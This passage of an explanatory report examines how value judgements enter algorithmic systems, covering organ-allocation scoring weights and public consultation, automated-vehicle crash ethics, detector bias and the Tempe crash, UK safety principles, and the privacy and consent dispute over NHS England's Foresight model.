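However, surveying people about the weights does not secure the consent of everyone the weights affect. Tom and Rosa cannot both get the lungs, and whoever loses may never have accepted the weights. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a more realistic standard, which they called accountability for reasonableness. People who disagree about priorities may still accept a decision if the reasons for it are public, fair-minded people would consider those reasons relevant, the decision can be appealed and revised in light of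 new arguments, and somebody enforces these three conditions.

The 2023 lung score does fairly well by this standard. OPTN published the weights, the simulations and its reasons. A doctor who thinks the score misjudges a patient can ask a review board for an exception on any factor except travel. Patients on the UK liver list, by contrast, have had no way to appeal their priority. The emergency change did worse. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, LifeLink of Georgia, an organ procurement organisation, wrote that many people did not understand why the board had departed from its committee's advice. But HRSA had a point about enforcement, because carefully chosen weights don't help a patient if the organisation offering the lungs skips that patient.

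The kidney experiment has trouble with relevance because different reasons can lead to the same choice and so the same score. A volunteer might pass over the heavy drinker because alcohol could shorten the life of the new kidney, or because they think drinkers deserve less help. Fair-minded people could accept the first reason more easily than the second.

### Who answers, and with what prejudices

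Neither group of respondents represented the public. Hospital staff dominated the lung exercise, and the kidney respondents were people who do small paid tasks online. Recruiting more volunteers would not fix this. The Moral Machine survey on automated vehicles had millions of respondents, but they were self-selected. Giving each group an equal say, as Alcorn did, limits the influence of the largest, but someone must then decide what counts as a group. That choice can change the result, since staff of organ procurement organisations ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

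A representative sample could still be prejudiced. In the UK study of behavioural predictions, 76.5% of 172 adults thought that lower predicted alcohol use should count in a patient's favour for a liver transplant. Addiction can reduce a person's control over drinking, and a patient denied a liver because of a prediction never gets the chance to prove it wrong. But most respondents seem to have distinguished between behaviour that affects the transplant and behaviour that does not, rather than simply rewarding people they approved of. Only 21.2% would have counted a patient's predicted contribution to society, and 24.7% a lower risk of future crime.

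One way to protect unpopular patients is to decide which facts may count before asking people how much weight each should get. OPTN did this when it limited the lung exercise to goals that fit federal law, so nobody could vote to penalise smokers. The kidney researchers let volunteers propose the facts, which is more democratic but protects unpopular patients less.

### People who change their minds

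Asking people to set weights also assumes that they have settled preferences. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking participants the same questions about who should get a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed in 6% to 20% of repeated cases.

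Random changes in people's answers do less damage when the weights combine answers from many people. Suppose 60% of a large group truly prefer patient A, and everyone has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer by accident. A would then get 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15, or 57% of the votes, and would still win. Random changes are a bigger problem for a system built to imitate one person, such as a particular doctor, because nobody else's answers offset that person's slips.

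If people change their answers because they have thought more about the question, their first answers are the wrong ones to use. That is a reason to give them time to deliberate before they vote, and 30 seconds per comparison is barely enough.

### Citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, perhaps 12 to 30 people recruited to resemble the wider population spend several days hearing evidence, questioning experts and arguing with one another. Van der Veer and colleagues ran two five-day juries of 18 people each in the UK for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (2021). One task was to choose between AI systems for matching donor kidneys with patients. In the healthcare cases, jurors generally preferred a more accurate system to one that could better explain its results, and they gave reasons that others could examine.

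Deliberation may also make people less inclined to favour the young. NICE's Citizens Council, a panel of 30 members of the public, concluded in the early 2000s that NICE should not value health more highly at some ages than at others, though age could count where it predicts benefit or risk. The kidney volunteers, by contrast, strongly favoured 30-year-olds. The two groups answered different questions in different countries, so this is only weak evidence for an effect of deliberation.

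Juries have their own weaknesses. The organisers choose the witnesses and frame the question, confident speakers can sway the other jurors, and 18 people are too few to give precise weights. A jury could instead decide which facts may count and why, and leave the comparisons to respondents in a larger, more representative survey. The jurors could then look at the simulated results and ask for changes.

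Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that people find it easier to debate outcomes than weights. In the 2021 simulations, raising the weight for travel from 10% to 15% led to nine more deaths on the waiting list and shortened the median distance between donor and patient by 70 nautical miles. A jury could sensibly debate whether to accept that trade-off, even if none of its members could say whether travel should make up 10% or 15% of a score.

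## Automated vehicles: whose safety counts

Researchers have collected answers about automated vehicles from more than two million people, compared with 196 in the lung exercise and 289 in the kidney survey. They used the Moral Machine, a website opened in June 2016 where visitors decide what a car should do when it cannot avoid killing somebody. In one scenario, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

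*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million choices about whom an automated vehicle should save, collected from 233 countries and territories. The experiment's website drew most scenarios from about 26 million possibilities. The people in danger varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some scenarios required a choice between humans and pets. Scenarios also differed in whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving them required a swerve. Because the website varied these factors randomly, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

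Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be saved than old ones, so users chose the young about three times in four. They also tended to save executives over homeless people, though by a smaller margin. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

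The strength of these preferences varied around the world. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster they called Eastern, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan. It was strongest in the Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Users there also favoured women and fit people more than users elsewhere did. Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, and users in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

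### Why a legislature can overrule a survey

Germany had already rejected some of these preferences. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, engineers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. The ninth prohibits any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. In 2021 the German parliament put the main idea into law, requiring that a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system give human life the highest priority and not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics.

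Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They also argue that people who dislike the ethical rules behind automated vehicles will not buy them or tolerate them on the road. These concerns are a reason to explain the rules well, but a weaker reason to change them, because the respondents to their survey were volunteers, answers differed by region, and studies of kidney allocation have found that people often answer the same moral question differently a few days later.

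Even a perfect survey showing that most people would rather save executives than homeless people would give a legislature no reason to let cars aim at homeless people, since equal protection is most useful to people whom the majority values less. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a similar principle in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save others.

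Age is a harder case than status. Everyone starts out young, so a rule that favoured the young would treat people alike over a whole lifetime, and it would save more years of life. Someone who accepts that second aim in the liver score might therefore find the German ban too strict. But a transplant service has to rank patients because it has too few livers, while a car maker can usually reduce the danger to everyone by slowing the car or improving its brakes.

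The German rules forbid offsetting one victim against another, but allow that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". This plausibly means that a manufacturer may design a car to injure fewer people overall, which lowers everyone's risk in advance, but may not program it to sacrifice a particular bystander to save two others. The rules also forbid people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved in it.

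The ban also allows extra care around children. A driver who sees a child on the pavement slows down because children run into the road. The driver is using age to predict behaviour, without judging whose life is worth more.

### How rare crash dilemmas are

Critics object that the Moral Machine misdescribes driving. Its users know exactly who will die under each option, and the researchers concede that such certainty is technologically unrealistic. A real car estimates, with some error, whether an object is a person who might step forward. If it has time to compare possible victims, it usually has time to brake, which is why the scenario has the brakes fail. The German commission similarly said in its eighth rule that choices between one life and another depend so much on the situation that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

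Awad and colleagues reply that society needs an agreed answer however rare these cases are. That is a reasonable argument for having a rule, and the German ban is one. But a regulator that focused on dilemmas would neglect value judgements that affect every journey.

Speed is the simplest of these. Suppose a child steps into the road 12 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops after about 9 metres. From 50 km/h, it covers almost 7 metres before it starts to brake, and hits the child at about 40 km/h. Driving at the lower speed along a 500-metre street adds 24 seconds to the passengers' trip. Whoever sets the car's speed on streets where children might appear has decided how much of the passengers' time to give up for a given reduction in the risk to children.

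The space a car leaves other road users also affects who bears the risk. A car between a cyclist and a lorry can move away from the cyclist only by moving towards the lorry, which shifts some risk to its own passengers. Passengers have a reason to prefer a car that protects them whatever the risk to others. They or their taxi company are the manufacturer's customers, which gives them influence that the cyclist lacks.

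### A planner with explicit weights

A motion planner is the part of a car's software that chooses its path and speed. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner with explicit rules for dividing risk among road users. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

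The researchers estimated harm from US crash records, using the speed, mass and angle of the collision, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and sex, much as the German rules require. Ignoring age protects old people from being valued less, but it also means the planner will tend to underestimate their risk, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to suffer serious injury in the same collision.

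The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk if there is a safer one. It might stay behind a group of cyclists, for instance, because overtaking exceeds the limit. Among the acceptable paths it picks the one with the lowest combined cost in risk, discomfort and lost time. If no path is acceptable, it considers only the cost in risk:

risk cost = B × (average risk) + E × (average difference in risk between people) + M × (worst possible harm)^γ

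B, E and M are the weights on the three terms. The first term favours the lowest total risk, the second favours equality, and the third protects whoever could suffer the worst injury, however unlikely it is. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the third term so that a severe but very improbable injury does not outweigh everything else.

In this invented example, a cyclist swerves in front of a car with one passenger, while a lorry is alongside and another vehicle is close behind. The collision probabilities are far higher than in normal driving, so every path exceeds the limit. For simplicity, only the passenger and the cyclist count. If the car moves towards the lorry, the passenger has a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2. This gives a risk of 0.010, which appears as 10 in the table because all its figures are in thousandths. The worst possible harm is 0.8 for the first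 two options and 0.3 for hard braking, and γ is 20.

| Option | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Worst-harm term | Cost with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 16 | 8.5 | 15 | 11.5 | 35.0 |
| Move towards the lorry | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 3 | 11.5 | 17 | 0 | 28.5 |

A planner that used only average risk would pass close to the cyclist. With all three weights equal to 1, the car moves towards the lorry. If M doubles, the costs become 46.5, 34 and 28.5, so the car brakes hard, which makes a mild collision from behind likely.

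The exponent γ matters as much as the weights. If γ were 10 instead of 20, the worst-harm term for the first two options would rise from 11.5 to about 107, and the car would brake hard even with equal weights. If a public consultation set B, E and M but engineers chose γ, the engineers would still be making much of the decision.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the equal-weights planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk, using 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the highest risks, the equal-weights planner shifted some from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, reducing the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm under the equal-weights planner as under the selfish one, which the researchers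 attribute partly to the small number of crashes.

They leave the weights unspecified and want road users to agree on them. They suggest that countries, or even individuals, might choose different weights. Individual choice suits a car owner less well than it suits a cancer patient, because the patient bears the consequences of her own priorities, while a cyclist would bear much of the risk of the owner's settings.

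### Pedestrians the detectors miss

A planner can protect only the people the car has detected. If the detector misses a child, the planner leaves the risk to that child out of its calculation, whatever weights it uses. Equal treatment therefore depends on how well the detector works for different people.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, all commonly used by researchers, on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. The image collections did not record pedestrians' age or sex, so the team labelled thousands of people by hand. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did significantly worse on children.

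On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones, a gap that was not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors had significant gaps of 2 to 4 percentage points, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Only one of the four image collections had enough dark-skinned pedestrians for this comparison.

Darkness made detection worse for everyone and widened some gaps between groups. At night the detectors missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. They missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

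As with the X-ray classifiers, an average would hide most of this. One of the most accurate detectors missed 26.1% of children but only about 5.9% of pedestrians overall. The overall rate was much lower because so few of the people in the images were children.

Adding pictures of children to the training data might not close the gap. Children take up less of an image, and the detectors tended to miss small figures of any age. Li and colleagues did not retrain the detectors on different data, so their study cannot separate the effect of size from that of having few children in the training data. If size is the main cause, better cameras or lower speeds near schools may help more than balancing the dataset.

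These miss rates do not apply directly to cars on the road. The detectors worked from single photographs, while an automated vehicle records a pedestrian in many frames and often has radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The study still gives regulators good reason to ask manufacturers for separate results for children, especially at night.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

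The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At different moments it labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movements to predict where she would go. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

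Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay made the ride smoother but reduced safety in a real emergency. Uber assumed the human operator would step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from the crosswalk among the contributing factors.

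The missing category was mainly a factual mistake, since people cross roads everywhere, but it gave less protection to anyone who broke a traffic rule. Many Moral Machine users would have done the same on purpose. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner can also do this, through another term that gives less weight to the risk faced by a person who is responsible for the danger. They keep the reduction below 100%, so the car always gives some weight to that person's safety. They also acknowledge that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

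The problem lay in how engineers had programmed Uber's software to interpret what it detected, so a description of its training images would probably not have revealed it. A list of the pedestrian behaviours the software accounted for, or a test with somebody pushing a bicycle across a track, could have revealed it.

### The British safety standard

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and to consider it when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten draft principles in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026)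 says the government expects the full regulatory system to be ready by late 2027.

The draft requires a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that setting one could delay vehicles that would save lives.

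The sixth principle deals most directly with whose safety counts. Vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose human drivers in a town seriously injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists a year, and automated vehicles would change those figures to 20 and 45. Total serious injuries would fall from 100 to 65, but pedestrians and cyclists would be worse off. The principle gives a regulator grounds to object, but it does not define "disproportionate", so someone will still have to decide whether five extra injuries are too many.

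The draft also sets no numerical target. The department argues that early British fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they have met one. That is true, especially for injuries among children or wheelchair users. Until fleets grow, regulators will have to judge these groups' safety mainly from tests of how a vehicle behaves.

Under the tenth principle, if a developer uses data from human drivers to build or assess a vehicle, the data should be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, and of comparable places. This would help to stop a car from learning bad driving habits or those of other countries. However, the wording does not address whether children or disabled pedestrians appear often enough in the images. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with it better.

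The Department for Transport's summary of the call for evidence shows who helped to shape the draft. The call received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, including nine from insurers, seven from developers or manufacturers and 11 from safety and road-user groups. No disability group or university responded. The department also commissioned six workshops with members of the public, who moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard but found the phrase ambiguous.

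### What companies report and publish

US regulators collect information mainly about crashes. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and in 2025 it relaxed some of the requirements. The reports include details such as time, place, speed and injuries. Companies can ask the agency to keep their account of a crash confidential, and the order does not require them to describe their training data.

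EU rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities. A planned UN regulation would add a structured safety case, in which the manufacturer sets out its claims and the evidence for them. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

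Companies disclose more about results than about training data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, published a comparison of its cars with human drivers covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The Department for Transport reports that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

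These large differences suggest that Waymo's cars detect pedestrians far more reliably than the research software that Li and colleagues tested. The safety gains also seem to extend well beyond the passengers. But the figures do not separate children from adults or night from day. Waymo has released a sample of its driving recordings to researchers since 2019, but not the full data behind its vehicles. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether children benefit as much as adults, or how the company weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's delay.

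In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that results from US cities would hold on London's complex roads. The committee also heard from Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's director of transportation when driverless taxis arrived there, who questioned the operators' safety claims.

In September 2026, London had no driverless taxi service. Britain had opened a permit route for driverless services in May, but nobody had used it (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). London's first robotaxi service, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, operates under a private hire licence and so legally needs a human driver.

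The national government needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to grant driverless permits, though TfL has no say over tests on the same streets. The consent requirement gives Londoners who will never ride in these cars an indirect way to influence the terms. The committee wants TfL to use it to demand clear plans for sharing data, protecting passengers and serving disabled people. The vehicles on trial cannot carry a wheelchair user, and the companies plan to remove the driver, who might help an older or disabled passenger get in. In October TfL had still not said when it would publish its criteria for consent.

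## NHS Foresight: privacy and consent in national training data

One way to avoid leaving groups out of training data is to use everybody's records. Researchers at University College London and King's College London came close to this with Foresight, a model they trained on the records of about 57 million people in England, without asking their consent, to predict future health events. In May 2025 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, paused the project after doctors' representatives objected.

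Foresight works like a language model, with medical events in place of words. The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of codes for events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions, then trained the model to predict what comes next. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a presentation on the project, explains that the model can estimate the chance of any outcome in its vocabulary at any future time. An earlier version learned from the records of 1.5 million patients at one London hospital. The national version used more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, lists 29 linked datasets, including records of maternity care, mental health treatment, deaths and visits to general practitioners (GPs).

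### Permission meant for the pandemic

The dispute was mainly about the GP data. Each practice in England is legally responsible for its patients' records and decides who may see them (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). During the pandemic, the government directed practices to send coded records to a central collection. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* confirms that this direction covered COVID-19 purposes only.

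Foresight's researchers got access to the data through an older agreement with a group of universities studying COVID-19 and heart disease. The health minister Gillian Merron described the arrangement in a written answer to Parliament (Merron, 2025, *Medical Records*). A committee that included an NHS representative could approve individual projects. Independent advisers reviewed the agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022 but did not review the projects.

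The legal case therefore depends heavily on whether Foresight was COVID-19 research. Its full title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and predicting who will become seriously ill in an outbreak is plainly pandemic work. NHS England also listed uses beyond COVID-19 as a later aim, which implies that it thought the existing work stayed within the limit. But the plan in the register entry is for "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", with possible uses such as screening and simulated drug trials, and it fits the permission less well than the title does.

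Foresight's privacy protections were substantial. NHS England replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code. Approved researchers worked inside its Secure Data Environment, a closed computer system that the records and the trained model could not leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data, the model or its results.

### The objection and the pause

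The researchers announced the project on 7 May 2025. A week later, NHS England's data advisory group heard that this use of data was "novel", according to its *AGD minutes 15th May 2025* (2025). On 29 May a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked for a pause, and NHS England agreed the same day.

Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* quotes David Wrigley of the British Medical Association as saying GPs "were not aware" that data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model. The committee also asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England replied that privacy was central to the project and that strict controls kept the data secure, but agreed that its data protection officer should investigate.

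The researchers defended the project partly on grounds of fairness. One told Digital Health, in *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, that a model meant to benefit all patients must be trained on all conditions, and that national data includes minority groups and rare diseases that research often excludes. The team also pointed out that members of the public had helped to approve the project. That gave some patients a voice, but a few volunteers cannot consent for 57 million people. GPs cannot consent for them either, and they were defending their own authority over the records as well as their patients' trust.

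In July 2025 the campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office. The group's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that Foresight skipped the independent reviews NHS England promised for GP data. It adds that when NHS England sent the programme's other pending projects to its advisers in June, the advisers declined to support most.

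The outcome of the ICO's inquiry is hard to establish because its report does not seem to be public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account, reports that the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data, rather than Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute that led the programme. It also reports that the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project but found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules.

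Foresight was still paused in late 2026. In an August preprint, which medConfidential quotes, its researchers said they had trained several versions and measured their performance before losing access, but had not yet asked NHS England to check any results for release. NHS England's page describes "significant potential benefits" from Foresight, but nobody outside the project has been able to see evidence of them or of fairness to small groups, which was a main reason for using everyone's records.

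In February 2026 the government changed the rules to let approved studies use the pandemic collection of GP data for other research when their participants have consented, according to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reports that doctors' representatives warned that reusing the data without asking patients could damage trust, and that the health department replied that it would require explicit consent. The change would not cover a project like Foresight, which never sought consent from the people in its data.

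### Why removing names is not enough

A record without a name can still identify a person, because few people share the same combination of events. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. Her record still contains the dates of those births, along with every diagnosis.

A rough calculation suggests that even two birth dates may be enough to identify a mother's record. About 1,600 women give birth in England on an ordinary day. Suppose 500 of them have another child later, on dates spread evenly over 1,000 days. Someone who knew both of a mother's dates would have about a 60% chance of finding that only her record matched. A third date would be enough to identify almost all the rest. An ex-partner or colleague could easily know these dates and learn from the record about a psychiatric admission.

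This is why UK regulators treat such records as personal data even after the names have been removed. The secure environment greatly reduces the danger by letting only approved researchers see the data, but the records remain identifiable.

A trained model can also memorise its data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training text, some containing names and phone numbers. A few of these passages had appeared in only one document. With a model like Foresight, an attacker might enter the events they knew about a patient and ask for the rest. A correct answer would not prove memorisation, because the model might have predicted what usually happens to similar patients. An accurate prediction of something rare would be more worrying, because that explanation would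 be less likely.

No outsider has reported testing Foresight for this. ZME Science reported that Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, called protecting patients in powerful generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and said such models should stay under strict NHS control. The risk would grow if the model left the secure environment, for example to run in hospitals. Withdrawing one patient's data would also be difficult, because deleting her record does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

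### Secrecy and control

"Privacy" can mean secrecy, which fails when somebody learns what a patient wanted to hide, or control over use, which can fail even if no human ever reads the record. There is no public evidence that Foresight exposed anyone's secrets. The doctors complained that patients had given information for their care, practices had passed it on for the pandemic, and others had then used it for something else.

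Patients had limited ways to object. Foresight excluded people who had told their GP practice not to share their records, though ZME Science notes that this choice did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. England also has a national data opt-out for research and planning, but NHS England did not apply it to pandemic projects. medConfidential accepts that this exception was legitimate for real COVID-19 work. But if Foresight was broader than that, it used people's records despite their registered objections.

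An earlier case failed more clearly on both privacy and consent. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned doctors of sudden kidney injury. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the deal had "failed to comply with data protection law", as The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reported. The regulator objected mainly that patients had not been properly told about this use of their records and would not have expected it. It did not fine the trust, and it let work on the app continue under new terms.

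Foresight's designers avoided much of what went wrong at the Royal Free. They removed names, kept the data inside the NHS and gave the companies no access. These steps mostly protect confidentiality. The designers did much less to make sure that patients knew about the project, and patients' lack of knowledge was the central problem at the Royal Free.

### Who is missing when people can refuse

Letting people opt out can make the data less fair, because those who opt out may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people in a minority group of 1,000 have HIV. If 200 people opt out, including 40 with HIV who fear exposure, the remaining records show 60 cases among 800 people, or 7.5%, when the true rate is 10%. A model trained on these records would underestimate the group's risk by a quarter. Giving the group more weight would not help, because the rate in its records would still be 7.5%.

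A 2009 BMJ review by Kho and colleagues examined 17 studies that had asked patients for permission to use their medical records. About two-thirds of patients agreed. They differed from those who did not in characteristics such as age, sex, race, income and health, but the direction of the difference varied between studies, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction for these differences.

Asking for active consent can distort the data far more than allowing people to opt out. UK Biobank, a large health study, invited about 9.2 million people and recruited 5.5% of them. Fry and colleagues (2017) found that participants lived in less deprived areas than average, and that their death rate at ages 70 to 74 was roughly half the national rate. The 2026 direction on GP data is better for consent than Foresight was, but the studies that benefit from it will tend to describe healthier and wealthier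 people.

About one patient in twenty in England has registered the national opt-out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, which a minister blamed on mistrust of Palantir, the US company that supplies an NHS data platform. These new opt-outs amount to about 0.1% of the population, too few to distort a national model much unless they are concentrated in certain groups. But the increase shows a weakness in the argument for overriding refusals to keep the data complete. If people hear that researchers used their records without asking, more of them may opt out, which would leave worse data for the next model.

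### Noise that hides small groups

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person from a published result or a trained model. It guarantees that including or removing any one person's data changes the probability of every possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, one patient's presence can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely.

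A statistician can publish a count under this guarantee by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is 10. That noise would typically make a count of 5,000 people with diabetes wrong by 0.2% and a count of 20 people with a rare disease wrong by 50%. Both groups get the same protection, but the smaller group's figure becomes almost useless.

Training a model this way has a similar effect. Developers cap how much each record can change the model, then add noise to the changes. Unusual patients' records would often have changed the model most, so the cap removes more of what it could have learned from them. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that private training reduced a face classifier's accuracy more for people with dark skin than for those with light skin. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) trained private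 models to read chest X-rays and predict deaths in hospital. The models' accuracy fell steeply, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions.

Differential privacy does not always reduce accuracy so much. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) trained private models on 193,311 chest X-rays and found a modest loss of accuracy that mostly did not widen gaps by age or sex, though accuracy seemed to fall more for difficult diagnoses. A very large dataset helps because the added noise matters less when more patients share a pattern. With 57 million records, Foresight could probably use differential privacy with little loss of accuracy for people with common conditions. For someone with a disease that affects 50 people in England, the choice would still be between a model that might memorise her records and one that has learned almost nothing about her illness.

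### Letting auditors in

Publishing Foresight's training data would let anyone check who was missing from it and retrain the model to test its fairness, but also search for a mother of three's records using her children's birthdays. NHS bodies therefore offer outsiders more limited kinds of access.

A secure research environment lets people analyse records without taking them away. In OpenSAFELY (2025), a stricter platform for GP data, researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy records, the platform runs it on the real ones, and staff check the results before releasing them. This works well for a table of death rates, which staff can read, but they cannot read through a large model to see whether it contains a patient's history. Artificial records made by a model trained on real patients' records raise the same difficulty, and *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like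 LLMs* (2026) argues for testing such generators the way researchers test language models.

Auditors could instead run their own tests on the model inside the environment and take out only error rates for each group. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) makes a similar proposal for safety testing, in which medical findings leave the environment and the model stays. This seems the best available compromise, but someone independent has to decide which auditors get access. Foresight's preprint directs people who want access to the data to HDR UK, which should not choose its own auditors. The pause has also stopped the researchers from completing the bias tests they promised.

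Summary statistics are safer to publish, and dataset documentation standards already call for them. But they also serve small groups poorly, because secure environments usually withhold small counts to prevent identification. If the minimum count for publication were 10 and Foresight missed seven of the nine emergency admissions among people with a rare disease, an auditor could see the failure but could not publish the figures. Combining several years or similar diseases might bring the count up to the minimum, but would make the answer less precise.

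Public registers can help critics without revealing anything about individual patients. medConfidential noticed that the preprint's list of datasets omits the one NHS England built during the pandemic to improve its records of ethnicity. The register's list omits it too. The researchers may have taken ethnicity from hospital or GP records, but those are less reliable, so outsiders have a specific reason to question how well the team could test the model across ethnic groups.

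A register does little for people who don't know it exists. HDR UK's entry gives December 2023 as the approval date, yet GP leaders said in 2025 that they had not known about the project, and medConfidential found that NHS England's own register described only the wider programme. medConfidential wants the NHS App, which patients already use, to show them every project that uses their data. That would reach far more people, but they would also need a way to refuse that takes effect before training starts, because telling them afterwards does not remove their records from the model.

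## Disclosure rules: the US label for predictive tools and the EU AI Act

US regulators put a description of each predictive tool inside the software that hospital staff already use, rather than in a public register like the one that listed Foresight. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to supply 31 facts about every predictive tool they include, such as who was in its training data and how they checked it for fairness. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

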